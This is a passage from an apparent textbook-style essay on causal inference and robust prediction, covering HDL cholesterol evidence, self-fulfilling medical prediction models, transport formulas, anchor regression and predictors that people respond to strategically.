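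These errors can reverse a decision. If a treatment's side effects are as bad as 0.7 points of disease for each unit it lowers the risk factor, the treatment is worth having, but the stable pair's weight of 0.5 suggests that it isn't. A cheap drug that only lowers the test reading would wrongly appear to be good value.

The forecast is still useful to the doctor, as a starting point. Take a patient with a risk factor of 2 and a test reading of 4. The stable pair forecasts a score of 3. A treatment that brings the risk factor down to 0 lowers the score by 2, so the patient can expect a score of 1. Putting the new risk factor and the old reading into the predictor would give 2. The regression on the risk factor alone would give 0, because it ignores the evidence from the test that this patient is sicker than the risk factor suggests. (This calculation makes stronger assumptions than an average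 effect does. The treatment has to work equally well for everyone, and the other influences on this patient's disease have to persist.)

### HDL cholesterol

HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol, is a real feature of this kind, or close to it. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, found that people with more HDL had fewer heart attacks in each of four long-running cohorts from the United States, Denmark and Sweden. Each extra milligram per decilitre was associated with 2–4% lower odds of a heart attack. For an increase of one standard deviation, the odds were 38% lower (odds ratio 0.62).

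Voight and colleagues tested whether HDL was responsible using Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited gene variants as a natural experiment. Parents pass on their variants at random, so carriers of a variant that raises HDL should otherwise resemble non-carriers. If the variant affects the heart only through HDL, any difference in heart attacks is an effect of HDL. They chose a variant of the gene LIPG that raises HDL by 0.14 mmol/L and had no detectable effect on other risk factors. If the whole association between HDL and heart attacks were causal, carriers should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack. Among 20,913 people with a heart attack and 95,407 without, the odds ratio was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). A score built from 14 other common variants gave an odds ratio of 0.93 per standard deviation of HDL (0.68 to 1.26), compared with the 0.62 expected if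 the association were causal. The same method found a large effect for LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, so it can detect the effect of a lipid.

The result for the single variant has not held up. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, studied the same variant using data with almost six times as many cases and a slightly broader outcome, coronary artery disease. The odds ratio was 0.90, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.95, which is compatible with the benefit that Voight and colleagues had expected but not found. But higher HDL due to variants in two other genes, LCAT and LIPC, was associated with more disease, with an odds ratio of 1.28 per standard deviation for each gene.

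Thomas and colleagues suggest that the HDL level is a stand-in for something nobody had measured, which is how well the body moves cholesterol out of the artery walls. Only some ways of raising HDL would improve this. If they are right, the effect of raising HDL depends on how it is raised, and writing do(HDL = $x$) hides this because the notation doesn't specify how the doctor gets HDL to $x$.

Drug trials support this, though the most famous one is hard to interpret. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL. According to the review *Unravelling HDL*, the drug raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by nearly 25% in a trial with 15,067 patients, yet the rate of cardiovascular events rose by a quarter and more patients died. The trial ended early. According to the review *Obicetrapib*, researchers later found that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and the hormone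 aldosterone through effects unrelated to CETP, which later drugs of this class did not share. The trial therefore measured the combined effects of torcetrapib, not the effect of raising HDL alone.

*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects cannot be the whole explanation, because they would have had to cancel the expected benefits of more HDL and less LDL as well as cause the extra deaths. The calculation assumes that the extra HDL should have cut deaths by 75%, so it is a good reason to doubt a benefit of that size, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Dalcetrapib provides clearer evidence because it raised HDL by 31–40% without changing LDL, and patients did no better, according to *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies*. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* reports that a third drug, anacetrapib, did reduce cardiovascular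 events. But anacetrapib also lowers LDL substantially, so the reduction can't be attributed to HDL.

A model that forecasts heart attacks should include HDL, but a doctor who prescribes a drug because it raises HDL is assuming that raising HDL lowers the risk of heart attacks, and the evidence for that is poor.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

In the HDL case, the mistake would be to act on a feature, but acting on the forecast itself can also be a mistake. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. The therapy has unpleasant side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients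 with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they stop receiving the therapy, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to it.

In a made-up example, half of the patients have slow tumours, and 60% of these survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The AUC, the usual measure of how well a model separates two groups, is here the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half.

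| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The policy causes one in ten patients to die within six months, but the model's AUC improves, so anyone who monitored only the AUC would call the deployment a success.

A model's performance can also fall because doctors are using it to help patients. Suppose a model identifies a high-risk half of patients, 40% of whom would have a heart attack without treatment, compared with 10% of the other half. If doctors give the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk, heart attacks fall from 25% to 15% of all patients, and the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would lose a tool that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

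Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that whether such a policy does harm depends only on whose treatment changes and what the treatment does for them, not on how accurate the model was on historical data. Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model has a single yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. In that setting, three facts are enough to determine whether the model did harm: whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, what the old policy was, and whether the AUC rose or fell. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and harm occurred even when the treatment effect differed little between groups.

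Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual frequencies, is more informative. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 20% do after deployment, so checking calibration would show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect. A perfectly calibrated model that helps doctors choose better treatments must therefore become miscalibrated after deployment.

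The radiotherapy and joint-replacement examples both use predicted survival to ration a treatment, but a new hip is assumed not to affect survival over the year, whereas radiotherapy does. The medical centre treated a rain-dance problem as an umbrella problem. It couldn't have discovered this mistake from its records, because every past patient had received radiotherapy. The relation between tumour growth and survival was stable only while the treatment rule stayed the same.

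Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing such a model like a treatment, by giving randomly chosen clinicians access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier but weaker, because other things also change over time. They also recommend building models that predict the outcome under each available treatment, rather than under whatever doctors happened to do.

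### When a predictive model is enough

One might object that a good enough predictive model may be all one needs. If the model takes the treatment as an input, it can predict the outcome with and without the treatment, and the difference should be the treatment's effect.

Sometimes it is. In data from a randomised trial, no other variable influenced who got the treatment, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(A = a)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A = a].$$

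Any method that predicts the right-hand side accurately also gives the effect in that population.

Without randomisation, it can still work if the data include the right other variables. Take a treatment that helps young patients more than old ones, and that doctors give mostly to the young:

| | Share treated | Recovery score, untreated | Recovery score, treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 50 | 60 |
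| Old | 20% | 30 | 32 |

If half of the patients are young, the treated score 54.4 on average and the untreated 34. The gap of 20.4 mostly reflects the fact that the treated are younger. To get the effect, we take the difference within each age group, which is 10 for the young and 2 for the old, and average over the ages in the whole population:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(A=a)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A = a, Z = z]\, P(z).$$

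This gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 6$. A predictive model with age and treatment as inputs predicts all four scores in the table, so the objection is correct in this case.

The formula is correct only if age is a valid adjustment set. Pearl's back-door criterion is sufficient for validity. It requires that no member of the set is an effect of the treatment, and that the set blocks every path in the causal graph between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Those paths carry the association that would exist even if the treatment had no effect.

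Checking this requires a graph, and the right set of variables to adjust for depends on which effect one wants to estimate. Hazard (2021), in *Causal vs Predictive Models, and the Causal Taboo*, gives the example of children who listen to Mozart and later do better on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Wealthy families play more Mozart and their children score higher, so the music predicts the scores without raising them. A commenter objected that the graph leaves out genes, which may influence both family wealth and test scores. This omission is harmless when estimating the effect of Mozart, because adjusting for wealth closes the path from the music through wealth to genes. It would be a serious mistake when estimating the effect of wealth on scores.

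Predictive accuracy is no guide to which variables to include when estimating an effect. In the hospital model, including the reliable test improves the forecast but biases the estimate of the risk factor's effect. In the hidden-habit example, including the questionnaire also improves the forecast, but it only lowers the risk factor's coefficient from 1.5 to 1.33. Recovering the true effect of 1 requires a record of the habit itself.

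Methods built for prediction can also discard variables that are needed to estimate an effect. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a regression with estimated coefficients of $1 \pm 0.001$ and $4 \pm 10$. A forecaster would do well to shrink the second towards zero. If $\pm 10$ is the standard error, keeping the variable adds more prediction error than dropping it unless the true coefficient is larger than 10 in magnitude. But if that variable is a confounder, dropping it biases the estimated effect of the treatment. The example also shows how an unbiased estimator can predict badly, because its estimates may be right on average over many samples but far off in any one of them.

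Could a perfect predictive model, trained on unlimited data, do without the graph? The causal hierarchy theorem, due to Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, shows that in general it could not. It concerns three levels of question: what we will see, what will happen if we intervene, and what would have happened had we acted differently. For almost every structural causal model, some other model produces exactly the same observational data but gives a different answer to at least one question about interventions. The same gap separates interventional data from counterfactual questions. ("Almost every" has its mathematical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but they make up a set of measure zero.)

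Reversing an arrow, as Bayes' rule allows, produces such a pair. In a hospital with average risk $a = 0$, the risk factor has variance 1 and the disease is $Y := X_1 + N_Y$. Now consider a model in which the disease comes first, with variance 2, and produces the risk factor:

$$X_1 := \tfrac12 Y + N', \qquad N' \text{ normal with variance } \tfrac12.$$

If the noise is normal in both models, the models imply the same joint distribution, so no amount of data on these two variables from this hospital can distinguish them. Lowering the risk factor by one lowers the disease by one in the first model but does not change it in the second.

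Causal questions can still be answered under the theorem, but the answers need something besides observational data. A graph can be enough, as in the example with age, and so can data from several hospitals. If a second hospital had an average risk of 3, its average disease score would be 3 under the first model and 0 under the second. But this comparison relies on the causal assumption that the hospitals differ only in what acts on the risk factor. A modeller needs such assumptions to decide whether to act, even if the training procedure doesn't use them.

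### Taking an effect to another population

An estimated effect has its own problem with new conditions, even if it comes from a flawless randomised trial. The effect of 6 in the last example is an average over a population in which half are young. In a town where 20% are young and 80% are old, the same treatment has an average effect of

$$0.2 \cdot 10 + 0.8 \cdot 2 = 3.6.$$

Nothing about the treatment or about anyone's body has changed. If side effects cost the equivalent of 5 points, treating everybody would be worthwhile in the first population and a mistake in the second. (Treating only the young would be better in both, which is a reason to report effects by group.)

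The calculation is an instance of the transport formula, which Pearl and Bareinboim developed. Write $P$ for the population of the trial and $P^*$ for the new one. Then

$$P^*(y \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_z P(y \mid \text{do}(a), z)\, P^*(z).$$

The trial gives the first factor, each age group's response to the treatment. The second requires only a count of ages in the new population, so nobody there has to try the treatment.

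We can check whether the formula applies by drawing a selection diagram, which is the causal graph with an extra node, $S$, that has an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. $S$ plays the same role as the environment $E$ in the hospital graph. Here the graph has arrows from age to treatment, from age to recovery and from treatment to recovery, and $S$ points at age. Since the question is about an intervention, we first delete the arrows into treatment. The formula is valid if age and treatment then separate $S$ from recovery. They do, because age blocks the only remaining path from $S$ to recovery, $S \rightarrow \text{age} \rightarrow \text{recovery}$. This is the earlier condition for an invariant set, applied to the results of an action instead of a forecast.

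If $S$ also pointed directly to recovery, say because the new town has worse aftercare, we could not block the path, and the trial alone would not be enough to determine the effect there. Leaving out an arrow from $S$ is therefore a substantive assumption that the two populations are alike in that respect.

Reweighting by a variable whose distribution differs between populations can make the estimate worse. Suppose the trial recorded who holds a senior travel card instead of recording age. In the first town, all the old people hold one and nobody else does. The second town has the same mix of ages but issues cards more freely, so 80% of people hold one. Reweighting by card would give 3.6, but the true effect is still 6. In the selection diagram, $S$ now points at the card, which has no influence on recovery, so the correct procedure is to use the trial's result unchanged. The figures for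 cards are the same as the earlier figures for age, so we can tell the two cases apart only from the diagram.

Reweighting also can't estimate the effect in groups that the trial left out. A trial with only young patients shows an effect of 10 but provides no information about the effect in old patients.

It also cannot correct for a difference in the action itself, which may be part of what happened with lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. Campbell (2026) notes in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* that human genetics had long supported lipoprotein(a) as a cause of cardiovascular disease. In the data of Voight and colleagues, a variant that raises it was associated with a 72% higher risk of a heart attack. The first large trial of a drug that specifically lowers it, pelacarsen, enrolled 8,323 patients with high levels and established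 cardiovascular disease. The drug cut levels by 78% on average, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), but it did not significantly reduce heart attacks, strokes and the other events the trial counted.

Both results may be right. A gene variant acts from birth, while the drug acted for a few years on arteries that were already diseased, so the variant's effect need not carry over to the drug. Alternatively, the variants may also harm the heart in some other way, which would make the genetic estimates too high. The two explanations have different implications for whether to treat people earlier in life, and it would take a different experiment to distinguish them.

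## Choosing which changes to guard against

A predictor is robust if it stays accurate under some set of changes, so a claim of robustness has to specify the set. Specifying it requires causal assumptions, because two causal models can fit the same data equally well and still imply different answers about which changes would reduce accuracy and which predictor would limit the loss.

### Two models of the same data

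Suppose a forecaster predicts $Y$ from a single feature $Z$. In model A the feature causes the outcome, and in model B the outcome causes the feature:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & Z := N_Z, && Y := \tfrac12 Z + N_Y, && \text{with noise variances } 2 \text{ and } \tfrac12;\\
\text{B:}\quad & Y := N_Y, && Z := Y + N_Z, && \text{with noise variances } 1 \text{ and } 1.
\end{aligned}
$$

All the noise is normal with mean 0. As in the earlier example of a reversed arrow, the two models imply the same joint distribution, in which $Z$ has variance 2, $Y$ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. In both models, the best predictor of $Y$ from $Z$ is $\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}Z = Z/2$, and its mean squared error is $1 - \tfrac{1^2}{2} = 0.5$.

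Now let something add 2 to the mechanism for $Z$. In model A, $Y$ still equals $Z/2 + N_Y$, so the error is $N_Y$ and its mean square stays at 0.5. In model B, $Z$ becomes $Y + N_Z + 2$, and

$$Y - \tfrac12 Z = \tfrac12(Y - N_Z) - 1, \qquad \text{with mean square } \tfrac{1+1}{4} + 1 = 1.5.$$

If we add the 2 to the mechanism for $Y$ instead, the error in model A is $N_Y + 2$, with mean square $0.5 + 4 = 4.5$. In model B, the feature rises with the outcome and offsets half of the change. The error is $\tfrac12(Y - N_Z)$, which now has mean 1 and variance 0.5, so its mean square is 1.5.

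| What changes | Error of $Z/2$ in model A | Error of $Z/2$ in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $Z$'s mechanism, by 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $Y$'s mechanism, by 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The best defence also depends on the model and on which mechanism may shift, so the same data can justify a weight on $Z$ of $\tfrac12$, 0 or 1. If the mechanism for $Z$ may shift by any amount, the forecaster should keep predicting $Z/2$ in model A. In model B, any nonzero weight on $Z$ risks an unlimited error, so it is best to ignore $Z$ and predict 0, with an error of 1. If the mechanism for $Y$ may shift by any amount, the best prediction in model B is $Z$, whose error is 1 however large the shift. In model A there is no defence, because $Z$ carries no information about the shift.

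Even with data from a second environment, we can't tell which model is right without an assumption about what changed there. Suppose the average of $Z$ is 2 higher and the average of $Y$ is 1 higher. Model A fits with a single shift in $Z$, but model B fits equally well if both of its mechanisms shifted by 1.

### Mark, bound, choose

A forecaster who wants a robust predictor can proceed as follows.

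1. Mark the mechanisms that may change, on a causal graph if there is one.
2. Bound how far each of them may move.
3. Choose the predictor whose worst error over all the permitted changes is smallest.

In the hospital model, suppose that the average risk $a$ may take any value, that no machine's calibration error $c$ exceeds $C$ in size, and that everything else stays fixed. The weights on the three features must add up to 1, because otherwise the error would grow without limit as $a$ does. The mean squared error is then

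$$w_1^2 + w_3^2 + w_2^2\,(1 + c^2),$$

which is largest when $|c| = C$. The weights that minimise this largest value are

$$w_2 = \frac{1}{3 + 2C^2}, \qquad w_1 = w_3 = \frac{1 + C^2}{3 + 2C^2}.$$

With $C = 2$, the badly calibrated test gets a weight of $1/11$ and the worst error is 0.45. This is better than dropping the test and using only the stable pair, which gives an error of 0.5 everywhere, or weighting all three features equally, which gives a worst error of 0.78. The small weight also limits the damage if the bound proves wrong. The stable pair only becomes better once a machine is off by more than 3.08.

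As $C$ grows, the weight goes to zero and the predictor approaches the stable pair. The bound therefore matters as much as the marking, and the two call for different knowledge. An engineer who knows how the machines work can say whether calibration may drift, but it takes maintenance records to say how far. (These are the weights, and the threshold, that least squares gave earlier for calibration errors of variance $C^2$. A forecaster who can collect data from hospitals with machines that bad therefore gets the same protection from ordinary training.)

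### When every feature may change

In a linear model, if every feature may undergo any intervention and the mechanism for $Y$ stays the same, the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) restates this known result.

The reason is simple. Let $\beta$ be the causal coefficients and $b$ those of some other predictor. An intervention that sets the features to $x$ makes the outcome $\beta^{\top}x$ plus noise, so the other predictor's mean squared error is

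$$\big((\beta - b)^{\top}x\big)^2 + \text{variance of the noise}.$$

Unless $b = \beta$, some choice of $x$ makes the first term arbitrarily large. This holds even with hidden confounders, because the intervention removes their effect on the features.

This is the best-known theoretical case for predicting from causes, but it assumes a set of changes that few forecasters face. In the hospital model, the set includes an intervention that sets the reliable test's reading to a million. Using the risk factor alone is the right choice if that could happen, but if nobody can tamper with the reliable test, using it halves the error at no risk. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out more generally that causal coefficients are often needlessly conservative, because they never do better than least squares on the training distribution and may do much worse.

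The set is also too narrow for some purposes, because it leaves out changes to hidden variables. In the example with the hidden habit, suppose the habit is more common by $h$ at a new hospital. The causal coefficient of 1 gives an error of $2 + h^2$, while the ordinary regression coefficient of 1.5 gives $1.5 + h^2/4$, so the causal coefficient is worse for every $h$. In a simulation of the same kind by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the direct causal effect also did worse than least squares at every shift size they plotted.

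### Bounded shifts and anchor regression

Anchor regression covers the ground between no change and unlimited change. It needs an anchor, which is a variable such as the hospital, the year or the batch number that affects the system while nothing in the system affects it. The method divides each prediction error into a part that a linear regression on the anchor could have predicted and a remainder. Least squares gives both parts equal weight. Anchor regression multiplies the first by a number $\gamma$:

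$$\min_b\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{remainder})^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{part predictable from the anchor})^2\big].$$

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this sum equals the worst-case squared error over all shifts that push the variables in the same directions as the anchor did in training, up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as strongly. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives least squares. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental-variable regression, which recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the outcome only through the features. If the anchor also acts on the outcome directly or on a hidden confounder, the method cannot recover the causal coefficients, but the guarantee still holds and covers shifts in those variables too.

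Their worked example has an anchor $A$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, a hidden confounder $H$, and

$$X := A + H + N_X, \qquad Y := X + 2H + N_Y,$$

where $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1 and the least-squares coefficient is about 1.67. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ gives about 1.29, and it minimises the worst error over shifts of up to $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. If a fixed shift $t$ takes the place of $A$ in a new environment, the equations imply these mean squared errors:

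| Shift $t$ in $X$ | Least squares | Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient, 1, has the same error at every shift size, and that error is the lowest of the three only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. Someone who wants to change $Y$ by changing $X$ still needs the causal coefficient, because neither 1.67 nor 1.29 is a causal effect.

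The method learns the directions of possible shifts from the data, but the forecaster has to choose $\gamma$ based on how much larger they expect future shifts to be than past ones. If a machine's calibration never varied in training, no value of $\gamma$ protects against a change in that calibration.

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, object that methods that rely on a bound guarantee nothing once a shift exceeds the size assumed in training. In medicine and other settings where failures do harm, they want predictors that are immune to shifts of any size. In the table, though, a bound that is too small by almost half raises the error very little (5.33 against 5.00), while protection against unlimited shifts adds about a point of error whenever nothing has changed. The objection is stronger when nobody can say even roughly how large a shift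 might be, because the error grows with the square of the shift's size.

### Deleting the mechanism that may change

Subbaswamy and colleagues propose another way to get unlimited protection, which can keep information that feature selection would discard. Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which is not in the records, raises the risk of lung cancer. It also raises the risk of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. The modeller expects prescribing habits to differ between hospitals and everything else to stay the same.

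Feature selection gets nowhere here. On a selection diagram, the prescribing policy connects to cancer through

$$\text{policy} \rightarrow \text{aspirin} \leftarrow \text{smoking} \rightarrow \text{cancer}.$$

Including aspirin opens this path, and so does including chest pain, which aspirin affects. The only stable set is the empty one, so a stable model gives every patient the same probability.

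Subbaswamy and colleagues instead delete the unstable mechanism and predict with what remains. For cancer $T$, chest pain $C$ and aspirin $A$, this gives

$$P\big(T \mid C, \text{do}(A)\big) \;\propto\; P(T)\; P(C \mid T, A).$$

The surgery estimator estimates the probability that the patient would have cancer if aspirin had been given regardless of the patient's condition. It is named for the arrows it cuts in the causal graph.

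An example with made-up numbers shows how the surgery estimator works. Half of the patients smoke, and cancer affects 20% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers, so 12% overall. Of patients with cancer, 80% have chest pain without aspirin and 40% with it. For patients without cancer, the figures are 20% and 10%. For a patient without pain, the surgery estimator gives a 3.3% chance of cancer if they haven't taken aspirin and 8.3% if they have, since aspirin may be hiding the pain.

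Suppose the training hospital prescribed aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. An ordinary model would learn a figure of 11.9% for a patient on aspirin without pain, because aspirin there is also a sign of smoking. That figure is correct at the training hospital, but at a hospital with the opposite prescribing habits the correct figure is 4.9%, so the model is off by 7 points. The surgery estimator never uses aspirin as evidence of smoking. It is off by about 3.5 points at both hospitals, giving up some accuracy in training to avoid the larger error elsewhere.

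The same idea works when the outcome's own mechanism may change, in which case no set of features is stable. In model B, deleting the mechanism for $Y$ leaves only the distribution of $Z$ given $Y$. The value of $Y$ that best explains the feature $Z$ is $Z$ itself, and predicting that value was the best defence in this model.

Hidden variables can make the required probability impossible to compute from the data, although an existing algorithm detects when this happens. When several such estimators are available, choosing the one with the lowest training error can lead to worse performance in a new environment. In an example that Kühne and colleagues constructed for a later version of the method, this rule selects a predictor with an error of 0.25 in training and 0.75 in one of the possible new environments, over one whose error is 0.67 in all of them.

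### Searching for the worst plausible change

Many forecasters already have a model and want to know which changes would make it perform badly. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, search within limits set by the user for the change that most harms a model's performance.

In their example, a model predicts a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there is one. A test order is itself a sign of disease, so the model may depend on the hospital's testing policy. They describe a change of policy by adding $\delta_1$ to the log-odds that a sick patient gets a test and $\delta_0$ to the log-odds that a healthy one does. If doctors test 10% of healthy patients, for instance, $\delta_0 = 1$ raises that to 23%.

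Data from the training hospital are enough to estimate the model's error under the new policy. The estimate is a weighted average of the patients' losses. In this example, each healthy patient with a test counts 2.3 times and each healthy patient without one counts 0.85 times. When the policy change is large, a few patients dominate the average and the estimate gets noisy. Finding the worst $\delta$ this way is also hard, because the error can have several peaks. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the error by a quadratic function of $\delta$ around the current policy. They then maximise that function over $\delta$ within a fixed distance of zero, which existing algorithms can do efficiently. On a task of classifying gender from images, this method found more damaging shifts than reweighting did, in far less time.

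Without these limits, the worst policy is to test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do. Some other methods set limits in terms of statistical distance, or look for the subgroup on which the model does worst. Thams and colleagues give a simple case in which finding the 20% of patients on whom the model does worst amounts to choosing that same policy. A limit on testing rates is easier to judge, because a doctor can say whether a given rate is realistic.

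Their method also accepts factorisations of the data that do not follow the causal graph. For example, one could vary how testing depends on disease while holding fixed the distribution of age and test result given disease and testing. The search would still return a worst case, but it would involve a different distribution of patients' ages, and a testing policy cannot change patients' ages. Knowing this requires a causal graph, or at least the part that places age before testing.

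At the other extreme, a model that uses only age is unaffected by any change in testing policy, but it also ignores the test result. Kostin and colleagues give this kind of caution as one reason invariance methods do poorly on benchmarks, since the features these methods keep may be weak predictors of the outcome in the setting that occurs.

### When people respond to the predictor

Some changes happen because of the predictor. Suppose an insurer sets premiums using a model that predicts a driver's chance of making a claim from the car's colour and number of safety features. Both are correlated with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Customers can find out what lowers their premium by trying different answers on the insurer's website. Adding safety features lowers both the premium and the risk, but choosing a different colour may lower only the premium, in which case the model's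 predictions get worse.

Researchers have studied such responses under two names. In strategic classification, people change their features, with some effort or expense, to get a better prediction. Performative prediction more broadly covers models whose deployment changes the data they are later applied to. The usual remedy there is to retrain on the changed data until the model stops changing, but the final model may not be the best available, and the owner has to deploy a series of flawed models along the way. Kulynych (2022), in *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability*, shows that, for one causal account of how a model changes its surroundings, a model whose features form a Markov blanket of the outcome might need no retraining. This guarantee must depend on which features the model's users can manipulate, since a Markov blanket can contain an effect of the outcome that they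 can change.

Kühne and colleagues study the insurer's problem as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader commits to a predictor, and the follower sees it and then changes some features for their own purposes. The leader knows which features the follower can change but may not know what the follower wants, and cannot adjust the predictor after seeing the response. The follower cannot change the mechanism that produces the outcome, though the outcome may still change if its causes do.

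They compare a predictor built on the causal parents with one built on the stable blanket, which also includes the effects of the outcome that the follower can't influence. The second predictor is at least as accurate in every environment, but the follower might respond to it by choosing a harder environment. For two kinds of follower, the leader still does at least as well with the stable blanket as with the causal parents.

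The changes may come from an adversary who wants the predictions to be wrong. If the stable blanket performs at least as well as the alternative in every environment, its worst-case performance is also at least as good.

The other kind wants a high (or a low) average prediction and pays some cost for changing the features. Both sets of features are invariant, so both predictors are correct on average in every environment $e$:

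$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[f(X)\big] = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\big] = \mathbb{E}_e[Y].$$

The follower can therefore change the average prediction only by changing the average outcome. It has the same incentives under either predictor, so it makes the same choice, and the stable blanket is at least as accurate under that choice. If the insurer leaves out colour, customers as a group can lower their premiums only by becoming safer. The same is true in the hospital example. If hospitals were funded in proportion to predicted disease scores, a hospital that set its machine 3 units too high would raise the equal-weight prediction by 1 even though no patient was sicker, but the stable pair's prediction would not change.

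The ranking can reverse when the follower has other motives. In an example by Kühne and colleagues, the follower chooses between two environments and dislikes large squared predictions. The predictor based on the causal parents has an error of 0.25 in the first environment and 0.22 in the second. The one based on the stable blanket has errors of 0.25 and 0. The follower chooses the second environment under the parent-based predictor and the first under the stable blanket. The leader therefore has a larger error with the stable blanket, even though it is at least as accurate as the causal parents in both environments.

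### When the stable blanket is the best possible

These comparisons leave open whether some third predictor, perhaps one that makes cautious use of the manipulated features, would beat both. Kühne and colleagues prove that none has a lower worst-case error if the follower is able to make the manipulated features useless. More exactly, for every environment $e$ there must be another, $e'$, in which the stable blanket has the same distribution, and in which the effects of the outcome that the follower manipulates, together with everything downstream of them, add nothing to a prediction from the other features. The leader is free to use all the features, including these. Then for any predictor $f$,

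$$\sup_{e} R_{e}(f) \;\ge\; R_{e'}(f) \;\ge\; R_{e'}(f_{\text{SB}}) \;=\; R_e(f_{\text{SB}}).$$

The middle step holds because $f_{\text{SB}}$, the stable-blanket predictor, is the best possible in $e'$. The last step holds because the features $f_{\text{SB}}$ uses have the same distribution and the same relation to the outcome in both environments. Since $e$ was arbitrary, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error.

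Two simpler conditions are also enough when they hold together. The first is that the follower can replace each manipulated effect of the outcome with pure noise. The second is that no other direct effect of the outcome lies downstream of one that the follower manipulates.

Their counterexample shows why the position of the other effects matters. Let $Y$ be a fair coin flip. The follower controls a switch $X_2$, and a gauge $X_1$ shows $Y$ correctly when the switch is off. When the switch is on, the gauge shows the wrong value with probability $p$, say 10%. The stable blanket excludes both the switch and the gauge, which lies downstream of it. That leaves no features, and the best constant prediction, $\tfrac12$, has an error of 0.25. But the follower can make the gauge wrong at most 10% of the time, so a predictor that uses the gauge can keep its error to at most $p(1-p) = 0.09$.

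The result again depends on the bound on the follower. With calibration errors of up to 2, the stable pair in the hospital model was also slightly worse than a predictor that kept a small weight on the bad test. Leaving out every feature that someone might influence is best only against an opponent who can ruin those features completely.

In simulations by Kühne and colleagues with a linear model, the errors of the parent-based and stable-blanket predictors stayed constant however far the follower could go. The stable blanket's error was lower (their equations imply 0.083, against 0.16 for the parent-based predictor). The predictor with all the features did well against weak followers but got rapidly worse against stronger ones. In a nonlinear model, the stable blanket's error also rose somewhat. About 80% of that rise came from the follower pushing cases into a range where one of the effects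 is less informative about the outcome, which a follower can do without disturbing any invariance.

### The light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues also ran the game on a light tunnel, the kind of device Kostin and colleagues used to test their procedure. A lamp with red, green and blue settings shines down the tunnel, and each of three positions along it has an infrared sensor and a visible-light sensor. The outcome is whether the first infrared sensor reads above 12,500. The leader predicts it from seven features: the three colour settings and the readings from the four sensors at the second and third positions.

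Once the outcome is known, a program adjusts an infrared LED and a polarising filter, which affect only the sensors at the third position. In one of the three training environments, the program leaves both off. In the other two, it sets them to 20 and 50, or 8 and 20, when the outcome is positive. This makes the third infrared sensor highly predictive in training. The follower, who wants a low average prediction, can choose among up to 24 of 49 candidate environments. In some of these, the program reverses the pattern and lights the LED when the outcome is negative, so a model that relies on the third infrared sensor would do badly.

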